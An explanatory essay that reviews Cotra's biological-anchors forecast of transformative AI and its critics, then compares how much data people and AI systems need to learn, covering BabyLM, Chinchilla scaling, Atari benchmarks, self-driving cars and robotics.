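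John Crox compared these assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), and Alexander (2026) used the comparison to judge Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. According to the comparison, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it had grown by a factor of about 10.7. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Crox cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, which is within an order of magnitude of the $1 billion forecast for 2025.

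Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Alexander's figures imply that Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. The rest arose because the computing used for training grew faster than forecast, partly because developers started to spend longer on each training run.

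Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the calculation. She relied chiefly on a study of image classification programs by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened that to two or three years because researchers had been competing directly on image classification, and nobody could yet compete directly on building TAI. Using 16 months would have given an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, still well short of three. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have plenty to discover, than on easy ones such as image classification.

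Crox's own post gives a larger gap than Alexander's essay, with growth of about 12 times a year compared with 2.5 in Davidson's original version. Cotra's doubling times for the years after 2025 together also imply growth of about 2.5 times a year, though she expected spending to grow faster before then. In both accounts, growth was several times faster than Cotra and Davidson had assumed.

### Did the brain or the growth rate cause the miss?

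Alexander describes the journey from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to AGI as a matter of roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase in effective compute. If $g$ is the yearly growth factor and $n$ is the number of orders of magnitude, the time required is

$$\text{years} = \frac{n}{\log_{10} g}$$

Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at 3.6 times a year and 11.7 years at 10.7 times a year, a difference of 9.9 years. An anchor that is wrong by a factor of 100 shifts the date by 3.6 years at the slower rate and 1.9 years at the faster one. At the slower rate, an anchor would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to shift the date by 9.9 years.

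The human comparison still matters to the forecast, because the anchors differ by much more than a factor of 300,000. The next table shows the year in which steady growth from the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 would reach each anchor's median.

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
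| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the slower rate, a forecaster would have said 2029 using only the lifetime anchor, or 2052 using only the evolution anchor. The choice of anchor can therefore matter as much as the growth rate. It had little effect on Cotra's median because she spread her weights on both sides of the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander reports that using the medium-horizon anchor alone barely changes her result, and he can't tell whether averaging the anchors was a sound method or good luck.

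Steady growth of 3.6 times a year would reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2041, not 2052. But Cotra expected spending to be constrained by the size of the economy and algorithms to approach a limit, and she allowed for the possibility that no anchor would be high enough. These assumptions pushed her date back, and none of them is based on the brain.

Crox tested this more directly by changing Davidson's inputs one at a time. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the required computation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, with growth unchanged, moved it to 2032. Making both changes moved it to late 2028. Alexander attributes a forecast of 2030 to Epoch's growth figures, but Crox got a date that early only by also lowering the computation requirement. In Crox's version, the original requirement, which Davidson based largely on Cotra's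 anchors, delayed the date slightly more than the growth rate did.

The lower requirement is uncertain. Crox guessed that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and combined this with Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. He concedes that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. Still, it is based on what AI systems can do, so part of the improvement came from using a rough measurement of AI instead of a comparison with the brain.

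Epoch measured the growth error, but nobody can measure the error in the anchors until somebody trains a transformative model. Alexander calls the report's date about twenty years too late, but he was comparing it with other forecasts. In early 2026, forecasters expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. TAI had not arrived by December 2026, and Cotra had given it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, so the report's median could still turn out to be right.

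Events count against the lifetime anchor. If effective compute kept growing at 10.7 times a year, it passed that anchor's 10²⁸ in about 2025, and TAI did not arrive. Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, since METR has found that models can do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon length is how long a model in training waits for feedback. As she had suggested, a model that learned from quick feedback might well do long tasks. Effective compute also won't reach the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹ until about 2028, even at the faster rate.

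### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that AI won't use computation the way biology did, so the amount biology used doesn't tell us how much AI will need, even for the same task.

He also complained that estimates of this kind always put AI about thirty years ahead, which would suggest that forecasters adjust their assumptions until the answer feels reasonable. Cotra's forecast of 2050 and Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of 2029 both fit the pattern exactly. But Legg's average date in 2009 was only 19 years away, and Kurzweil didn't push his date back as time passed. In 2022 Cotra moved her date from 2050 to 2040, whereas a forecaster who always wanted thirty years would have moved it to 2052.

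David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, made a narrower criticism that supports Yudkowsky's first point. Shah noted that a forecaster in 1980 would have made the same estimate of the brain's speed, even though algorithms were much worse then. Cotra's adjustment for how human designs compare with nature's was supposed to account for this, but she based it largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026), Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

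Cotra's own halving times imply that twenty years of better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so a missing date is a serious gap. She also compared AlphaStar with a bee, whose brain does about as much computation, and judged the two about equally sophisticated. This comparison avoids the problem because its result would have been different with the software of 2000, but it relies on subjectively ranking a bee against a program that plays StarCraft.

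Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He reasoned that either current methods would work quickly or, if they needed until the 2050s, researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was probably right to expect AI sooner, but that it was current methods that worked quickly. Developers made their progress by scaling up neural networks and steadily improving them, as Cotra had assumed, without the kind of new paradigm that would have made her calculation irrelevant.

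Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, accepted most of the weaknesses that critics had found. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way of setting limits on the date. Training one enormous network with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force approach, and any better idea would only make TAI arrive sooner. The year when brute force becomes affordable is therefore what Epoch AI's summary calls a "soft upper bound". Yudkowsky expected a better method to be found, which is consistent with such a bound.

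This is a good defense of the claim that TAI is likely this century, but a weaker one of 2050 as the median, since anyone who reads the report as an upper limit should expect TAI earlier than that. Cotra did not read it that way in 2020, when her overall estimate was also about 2050. Even the upper limit depends on continued growth in computing and on TAI needing no more computation than the evolution anchor, which Cotra thought 90% likely.

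### How much did the answer depend on a few inputs?

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate calculation mostly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. If it does, developers can eventually afford almost any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution, and the details of the anchors hardly matter. Alexander replies that the calculation still gives a date. He adds that nostalgebraist picked the wrong input but was right that the answer depended on very few of them. Nostalgebraist had also briefly noted that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single study of image classifiers, and that forecast turned out to contain the largest error.

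Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research reviewed the report with two more years of data than Cotra had, and correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than she did. He also thought the results were overconfident. Cotra had used wide probability distributions for the computation required but single fixed values for quantities such as the halving time of chip prices, so her uncertainty was mostly about biology. If she had treated the growth rates as uncertain too, the early dates would have looked more likely, and a sensitivity analysis might have shown that algorithms were the input to study.

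David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to a post about *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Cotra weighted six very different hypotheses instead of arguing for one. This protects against a single bad anchor, but it also produces a distribution so wide that the result depends heavily on the weights, which are matters of judgment.

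Kokotajlo recalled replacing Cotra's inputs with his own around the time the report came out and getting a median of around 2030. A critic asked him what use the method was if it could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, and suggested that people start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that he thought working through the calculation had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that intuition still plays a central part. His result shows that the report's framework didn't require an answer of 2050. An enthusiastic review under *Draft report on AI timelines* similarly compared the framework to a climate model, in which people who disagree can change an assumption and see what follows.

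After Alexander's retrospective appeared in February 2026, people also argued about how far Open Philanthropy had relied on the report. Cotra had labeled it a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and had asked readers not to share its main graphs widely. Yet Karnofsky, the chief executive, called it the forecast he found most informative about transformative AI, with some caveats, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. He also said the method influenced his own expected dates more than anything else apart from his trust in other people's judgment. Cotra's disclaimer shows that Open Philanthropy had not formally adopted the date, but Karnofsky's account makes it hard to argue that the report had little influence there.

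## How much more data does AI need than a person, and why?

Cotra allowed for very long training runs partly because neural networks need far more experience than people do. How much more they need depends on what counts as experience.

The simplest way to compare is to count words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over eighteen years of sixteen-hour days, that comes to 210 million words, and Patel's own figure is about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls this close to a millionfold difference. At three quarters of a word per token, the human figure would be nearer 280 million tokens, but that change is small compared with the gap.

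A ratio of a million is near the top of the range. A corpus, or collection of training text, would need 200 trillion tokens to be a million times as large as a person's 200 million. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as large, and K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion is about 75,000 times as large.

### Do sight and sound count?

Children also learn by looking, listening and touching. Patel guesses that input from all the senses would total tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would cut the gap to a factor of hundreds or thousands.

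A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong gets a much larger figure by counting bits. About a million nerve fibers leave each eye, and each carries about 10 bits per second, a rate that comes from measurements on guinea pigs. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the essay lets the second eye add only a fifth. A twelve-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, which gives

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8) = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

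The largest corpus used to train any of the openly released models on the essay's list has 40 trillion tokens. At about 4 bits of information per token, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has received 15 times as many bits as the model.

| What is counted | A person's total | A 40-trillion-token corpus is |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read by adulthood | 200 million tokens | 200,000 times larger |
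| All the senses by adulthood, in tokens | 10 billion to several hundred billion | Roughly 100 to 4,000 times larger |
| Signals from the eyes by age 12, in bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 15 times smaller |

The two sensory estimates differ so much because nobody knows how many of the eye's bits are worth counting. Patel's total is between 26 and several hundred tokens per waking second, while the essay's is 3 million. By the essay's measure, an hour in the same classroom delivers about 5 gigabytes through the eyes, mostly repeated views of the same walls and desks.

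Patel's main reply is that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, made the same point in a comment on the essay. He recalled that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, yet people born blind are about as capable as sighted people except where sight matters. If 99% is right, a blind twelve-year-old has received about a seventh as many bits as the 40-trillion-token corpus. Byrnes added that a fair comparison with sighted people would also have to count the images and video that models train on.

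Patel extends the argument to deaf people who sign and read, and says they take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is less convincing, because signed conversations are language too and should be counted.

Blind children receive far fewer bits of sensory data than sighted children, but they still learn through touch and sound that objects persist, that dropped things fall and that other people want things. This shows that raw bits are a poor measure of experience, not that people can do without such knowledge. A word count is a clearer measure, but it leaves out what children already understand when they hear a word. A child who hears "zebra" while looking at one only has to attach a name to the animal, whereas a model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the surrounding words.

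### How much do people already know?

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such prior knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player, without being told the goal, has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, fetch a key and open a door. They then redrew the game to hide particular cues, leaving its structure and shortest route unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version.

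| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects and ladders became plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Pictures misled, with ice cream and coins for dangers | 6.1 |
| As with disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders matched | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks stood among many decoys | 7.7 |
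| All these visual cues were hidden together | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did so. When all the visual cues were hidden, players wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. Many gave up, so the researchers had to raise the pay, and some of those who finished said they had done so only by memorizing the level.

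The changed pictures might have slowed players down simply because they were harder to make out, regardless of what the players knew. To check, the researchers ran a reinforcement-learning program on smaller versions of the game. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could be climbed made no significant difference to how long the program took. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because an assumption that they do is built into its type of network.

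Prior knowledge clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't show that it accounts for the whole gap. In an even simpler game, people needed about 3,000 inputs and the program needed about 4 million, more than 1,000 times as many. With the visual cues hidden, the main game took people 11 times as long, or about 20 minutes. At the same pace of play, that is about 60,000 inputs, still far below 4 million, even though the main game was too large for the program to solve at all.

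Even then, people still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. So priors are worth at least a factor of 11 in this game. Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 players went straight to a princess and ended the game, while a program moving at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much.

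### What could evolution have supplied?

Some of this knowledge comes from childhood, but some may be innate. A common explanation for the gap is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training, so a baby starts with the benefit of hundreds of millions of years of data.

Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the result. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but Cotra's figure of 750 megabytes is better, because the genome has about 3 billion base pairs and each holds two bits. The smaller figure strengthens his objection. Even if every bit of the genome described the brain, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, whereas a frontier model's parameters fill terabytes.

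Evolution could have supplied a general wiring plan, a learning rule and a set of rewards, even though it can't have set the connections one by one. Patel compares this to choosing the settings for a training run and the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, thinks the loss functions were more important. Innate curiosity, for instance, would lead a child to explore long before anyone offered a reward.

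A small set of rules can give a learner a useful head start. The LessWrong essay describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained a language model on patterns from simple grid simulations before it saw any text. To predict the next part of a pattern, the model had to infer a hidden rule and keep applying it. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Training it first on ten times as much web text helped less. Short programs generated the patterns, so a compact genome could in principle provide a similar head start, though a 1.6-fold gain is tiny compared with a 50,000-fold gap.

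### Would a model as large as the brain need as little data?

Larger models usually need less data to reach the same performance. Patel estimates that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is a crude assumption, the brain is about 20 times as large.

The standard formula for the effect of size comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the loss, or prediction error, as

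$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not completely predictable. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team trained to test it.

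Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of training compute, so that the product $ND$ is fixed. Making the model 1% larger then means using 1% less data. At the best division the two effects on the loss cancel out, which requires

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The parameter term is therefore $b/a$ times the data term, and the two together equal $(1 + b/a)\,B/D^{b}$. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term alone can then grow to that same total without making the loss any worse, so the model can manage with a smaller amount of data $D'$:

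$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded values, $a$ = 0.3392 and $b$ = 0.2849, imply a reduction in the data needed by a factor of about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values, $a$ = 0.3478 and $b$ = 0.3658, give a factor of about 7. A model 20 times as large, like the brain in Patel's comparison, would need about a quarter of the data.

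Patel rounds the limit to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different curve. But the limit applies only to a model that began with the best division of compute between parameters and data, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions models with 2,000 tokens per parameter. Most of the avoidable error in such a model comes from its small size, and with the corrected constants, unlimited parameters would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 180. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from developers' choice to save money, but dividing 50,000 by 180 still leaves a gap of nearly 300 times.

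The calculation also applies the formula far outside the range where it has been tested. A person with 200 million tokens and 100 trillion synapses has 0.000002 tokens per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for the few models with under 0.4 tokens per parameter, which did much worse than other models with similar compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further researchers extrapolate to larger amounts of compute. The formula also treats the effects of size and data as separate, and *Skaling* (2026) mostly got smaller errors by letting them interact. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the original advice on dividing a compute budget, but that advice is for ordinary training runs, not models with almost no data for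 their size.

So the exact limit could well be wrong, but the calculation makes it unlikely that anyone could match human sample efficiency just by enlarging today's models and training them the same way. It doesn't apply to different learning methods.

### Choosing experience and imagining it

People partly choose what they learn from. A child who doesn't understand something can ask about it, and a student can practice the step that keeps going wrong. In pre-training, a model gets whatever text comes next, including much that it can already predict. A reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that this difference explains some of the data gap, and expected models to learn more efficiently when trained on their own attempts.

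There is little direct evidence for this so far. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, tested a version of it in 2025. In its interaction track, a small model wrote text and a larger one corrected or scored it. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these models outperformed those in the main track, which only read text. But getting feedback on its writing is quite different from a model deciding what it needs to know.

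People can also learn by imagining what would happen. The LessWrong essay's main example is Dreamer 4, a 2025 system that learned to predict what happens in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practiced inside its own predictions and learned to find diamonds without acting in the real game. Earlier systems used 100 times as much data and did substantially worse. According to the essay, language models have no comparable stage in their training, so adding one could bring future gains.

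Byrnes doubts that imagination explains why people need less data than machines. Suppose the chess program AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 39,999,900 internally. He would still count all 40 million, because the program needed that much practice. A person daydreaming about chess isn't taking in much else, so imagined games take the place of other experience and can't multiply the total thousands of times. Another reader wondered whether the brain avoids this limit by running such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes found that implausible.

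The two sides are measuring different things. Dreamer 4 is a large improvement for a developer who is short only of real examples, such as recordings or patients. Someone asking whether the brain has a better learning method should also count the imagined practice, which makes the improvement much smaller.

### What can a model learn from a child's share of words?

The BabyLM challenge comes closest to a fair test because it limits the amount of training text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. The official collection mixes speech addressed to children with film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. Since 2025 the rules have also limited models to about ten passes through the text, because entrants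 with more computing power had been gaining an advantage by repeating it more often.

Models can learn grammar from this much data. The BLiMP test presents pairs of sentences that differ in a small grammatical detail, and the model has to give the correct one a higher probability. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, which tests language understanding more broadly, they remained behind both Llama and people. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first challenge that a human-sized dataset is enough for models to learn robust generalizations about language, though they don't yet learn them in a way that is plausible for people.

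Knowledge of the world is much harder than grammar to learn from so little text. A July 2026 leaderboard in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) shows this for models trained on 10 million words. The paper's own model, with only 12 million parameters, scored 71.2 on BLiMP, a test of grammar, while a GPT-2 model ten times its size scored 65.2. But on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge where guessing scores 50, the paper's model scored 49.1 and the GPT-2 model 50.6. In the 100-million-word track, the best EWoK score when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared was 59.5. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a secondary measure because it seems noisy. Small differences between these scores therefore mean little, but all of them are low.

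One would expect this pattern if children learn most of what they know about the world without words. If so, adding pictures should help, but no entry in the challenge's image track beat the organizers' own models. The organizers acknowledge that the track's ready-made image data may have held entrants back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for handling objects.

Imitating childhood in other ways hasn't helped much either. The most popular idea in 2025 was curriculum learning, which presents easy material first, but changes to the model's design or training objective worked better. The 2026 relational-attention model learned words in an order that didn't reliably correlate with the order in which children learn them.

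The latest leading result also shows how hard it is to keep the comparison fair. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) ranked first in the new track for English, Dutch and Chinese when they submitted, 11 points above their baseline, partly by having a large language model summarize and translate the training text. The small model stayed within its word limit, but the large one had learned to summarize and translate from a much larger corpus. Qwenfant is therefore good evidence that concise text makes better training material, but weaker evidence that a model can learn this well from a child's experience alone.

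### Getting more out of the same text

Developers had little reason to use data efficiently while new text was easy to get. Repeating a corpus up to four times works almost as well as collecting four times as much text, according to the LessWrong essay, but collecting new text has usually been the better option. Text is now becoming scarcer relative to compute. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%.

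They therefore asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a human upbringing. Under standard methods, more repetition and more parameters eventually made the models worse, because they began to memorize the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers fixed this by using about 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages memorization by continually pulling parameters toward zero. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

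They estimated by extrapolation that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combination of an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size. An actual group of five models achieved a factor of 3.75. A single small model trained on the output of eight retained 83% of the gain from combining them. In a separate test, they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens outscored one trained in the usual way on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold reduction in data.

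Synthetic text can help too. In 2025 Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those in its corpus, then added the new documents to the training text. According to the LessWrong essay, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought.

These gains are large for a couple of years' work on a problem that developers had mostly ignored, but small compared with the gap. A fivefold saving cuts it from 50,000-fold to 10,000-fold. We can't multiply that saving by the one from the Chinchilla formula, because Kim and colleagues already assumed models of unlimited size. Most of the methods also use more computation for each word of real text, so a model that needs less data won't necessarily be cheaper to train.

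### Learning from a few examples after training

All the figures so far are for training from scratch. Once trained, a language model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt, or use new software after reading the manual once. The LessWrong essay argues that this is the fairer comparison with an adult, who also has years of prior learning.

But models need a lot of data before they can learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues couldn't get BabyLM models to do it reliably. They cite a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, which found that networks developed the parts needed for in-context learning only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times as many as Patel's adult has heard and read.

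Patel also points out that trained models still need a great deal of data to improve at particular jobs. By his account, developers hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, so a lack of earlier schooling can't fully explain why models need so much more data.

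Both observations can be true, because they concern different kinds of learning. Learning from a prompt mostly works when earlier training has prepared the model for something similar. A company may need only a page of instructions to get a model to follow its house style. But if the job requires a skill the model's training never covered, the developer may still have to collect thousands of examples.

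## Were forecasts based on AI's need for data borne out?

Seeing how much more data AI needs than a person does, researchers often predicted that it would struggle with unfamiliar games, driving, housework and learning on the job. Some also expected the supply of text to run out. Several of these predictions are now old enough to check.

### Learning an Atari game in two hours

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) compared people with DQN, a DeepMind program that had learned 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of 924 hours, while the professional gamer who set the human baseline practiced for about two. DQN reached human level on 29 games. But in Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, it scored less than a tenth as much as the professional. Two members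 of Lake's team watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and reached the professional's average score within 20 minutes.

Lake and colleagues thought that people had several advantages over DQN. People know that objects are solid and persist, and that other people have goals. They build models of what causes what and use them to plan. They also combine familiar parts into new ideas and get better at learning with each task. The team took no position on whether these abilities were innate and gave no date by which machines would have them. They predicted that machines would learn faster and more flexibly if they had these abilities.

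Other researchers later turned the two hours into a benchmark. A program gets 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human baseline on both the mean and the median score. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced BBF, and *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an improved EfficientZero. In the table, random play counts as 0 and the human baseline as 100.

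| Program | Hours of play per game | Median score over 26 games | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | About 925 | 96 | Under 10, on a slightly different test |
| EfficientZero | 2 | 109 | 5 |
| BBF | 2 | 92 | 54 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2 | 129 | 25 |

By 2021 a program could therefore match DQN's median score with one five-hundredth as much play. A forecast that treated the 924 hours as a lasting limit on neural networks would have been wrong within about five years.

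EfficientZero used two of the ingredients that Lake and colleagues named. It learned a model of each game that predicted the result of each move, and it used the model to search through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Ye and colleagues improved the model mainly by training it to make its predicted next state match the one that followed. When they removed that step, the median score fell from 109 to 34. But they didn't build in knowledge of objects or of other players' goals, and the program started each game from scratch, so it couldn't get better at learning from one game to the next. It may have picked up some physics by learning to predict the screen, a possibility Lake and colleagues had allowed for.

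Frostbite doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Lake and colleagues chose it because it requires planning several steps ahead, yet BBF, which doesn't search ahead, scored twice as much there as EfficientZero V2. Results also varied widely between games, which the medians don't show. EfficientZero V2 beat the human baseline in 15 of the 26 games, with about 14 times the human score in Breakout, but it scored only 0.1% of the human score in Private Eye and zero in Freeway.

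These programs also learned only to raise the score. Lake and colleagues had listed other goals that a person could adopt at once in Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a little. The two-hour benchmark doesn't test whether a program can change goals this way. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) still used the benchmark to study how a program might learn many games from little play.

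### The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known comparison between how people and AI learn to drive. In a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he asked how most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours when a car can't learn to drive properly even with millions of hours of simulated practice. He said the inefficiency of existing learning methods was "why we don't have self driving cars".

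LeCun knew that teenagers bring earlier knowledge to learning to drive. They already understand that a car turned toward a cliff will fall off it, while a program without that knowledge might have to fall thousands of times to learn this. Patel also allows for this earlier learning in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that even if all sixteen years of a teenager's life count as training data, Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

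Driving a billion miles at 30 miles an hour takes 33 million hours, about 1.7 million times the teenager's 20 hours. Counting all sixteen years of the teenager's waking life, at sixteen hours a day, gives about 93,000 hours, which cuts the ratio to roughly 360 for every billion miles. Companies have used billions of miles, so a large gap remains.

Byrnes made the point without relying on the ratio. Suppose a developer let an existing program spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then gave it 30 hours in a real car. He argued that no known program would learn to drive like a person this way, because otherwise a company would have done it already. The LessWrong essay on data efficiency was less definite. It gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years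 of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer.

Companies did put driverless cars on the road, though Waymo's run only within chosen areas. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's work on autonomous driving, said that driverless cars were still few and that remote staff helped them more than people might expect. Some readers take Waymo's published crash data as proof that its cars are safer than human drivers. Yarrow Bouchard, a blogger who doubts that AGI is near, objected that people also drive on the dangerous roads that Waymo may avoid.

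LeCun's wording changed as well. In a later interview, quoted in *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he still said that "we still don't have self-driving cars". Gairola (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* that by February 2026 he was saying that no car could teach itself to drive in 20 hours. The second claim is narrower and easier to defend. The comparison with a teenager was a good guide to how cars would learn, but a worse guide to whether they would drive. Waymo got its cars onto the road without matching how quickly a teenager learns, by using far more data and limiting where the cars go.

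In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) tried something closer to a first driving lesson. They connected four general-purpose AI models, which probably had no special training in driving, to a real Toyota Corolla in a parking lot. Each model received camera images and set the steering and speed on a 127-meter course marked with cones. The car kept moving while the model produced its next command.

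GPT-6 Astra got about halfway on its first attempt and finished on its second in 4 minutes and 44 seconds, though a sixteen-year-old would need well under a minute. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way on its third attempt. The other two models never passed the first corner. After each failure they correctly described their mistakes, then drove much as they had before. Astra's success shows that a model trained for other purposes can learn a little driving from a single failed attempt, but driving in an empty lot at up to 3.5 meters per second is still far from driving in traffic.

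### Housework and the limits of text

LeCun also said that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher "in one shot", according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, and that nobody had built a domestic robot that could. This comparison has held up better. Patel reported in 2026 that developers had collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but that robots still couldn't do complex, open-ended tasks.

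A person can learn within hours to operate a humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control and do useful work with it, so the robots' bodies don't seem to be the main problem. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel concluded that robotics is mostly an algorithms problem. Without an efficient learner, developers have to send robots into a thousand different homes to learn to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

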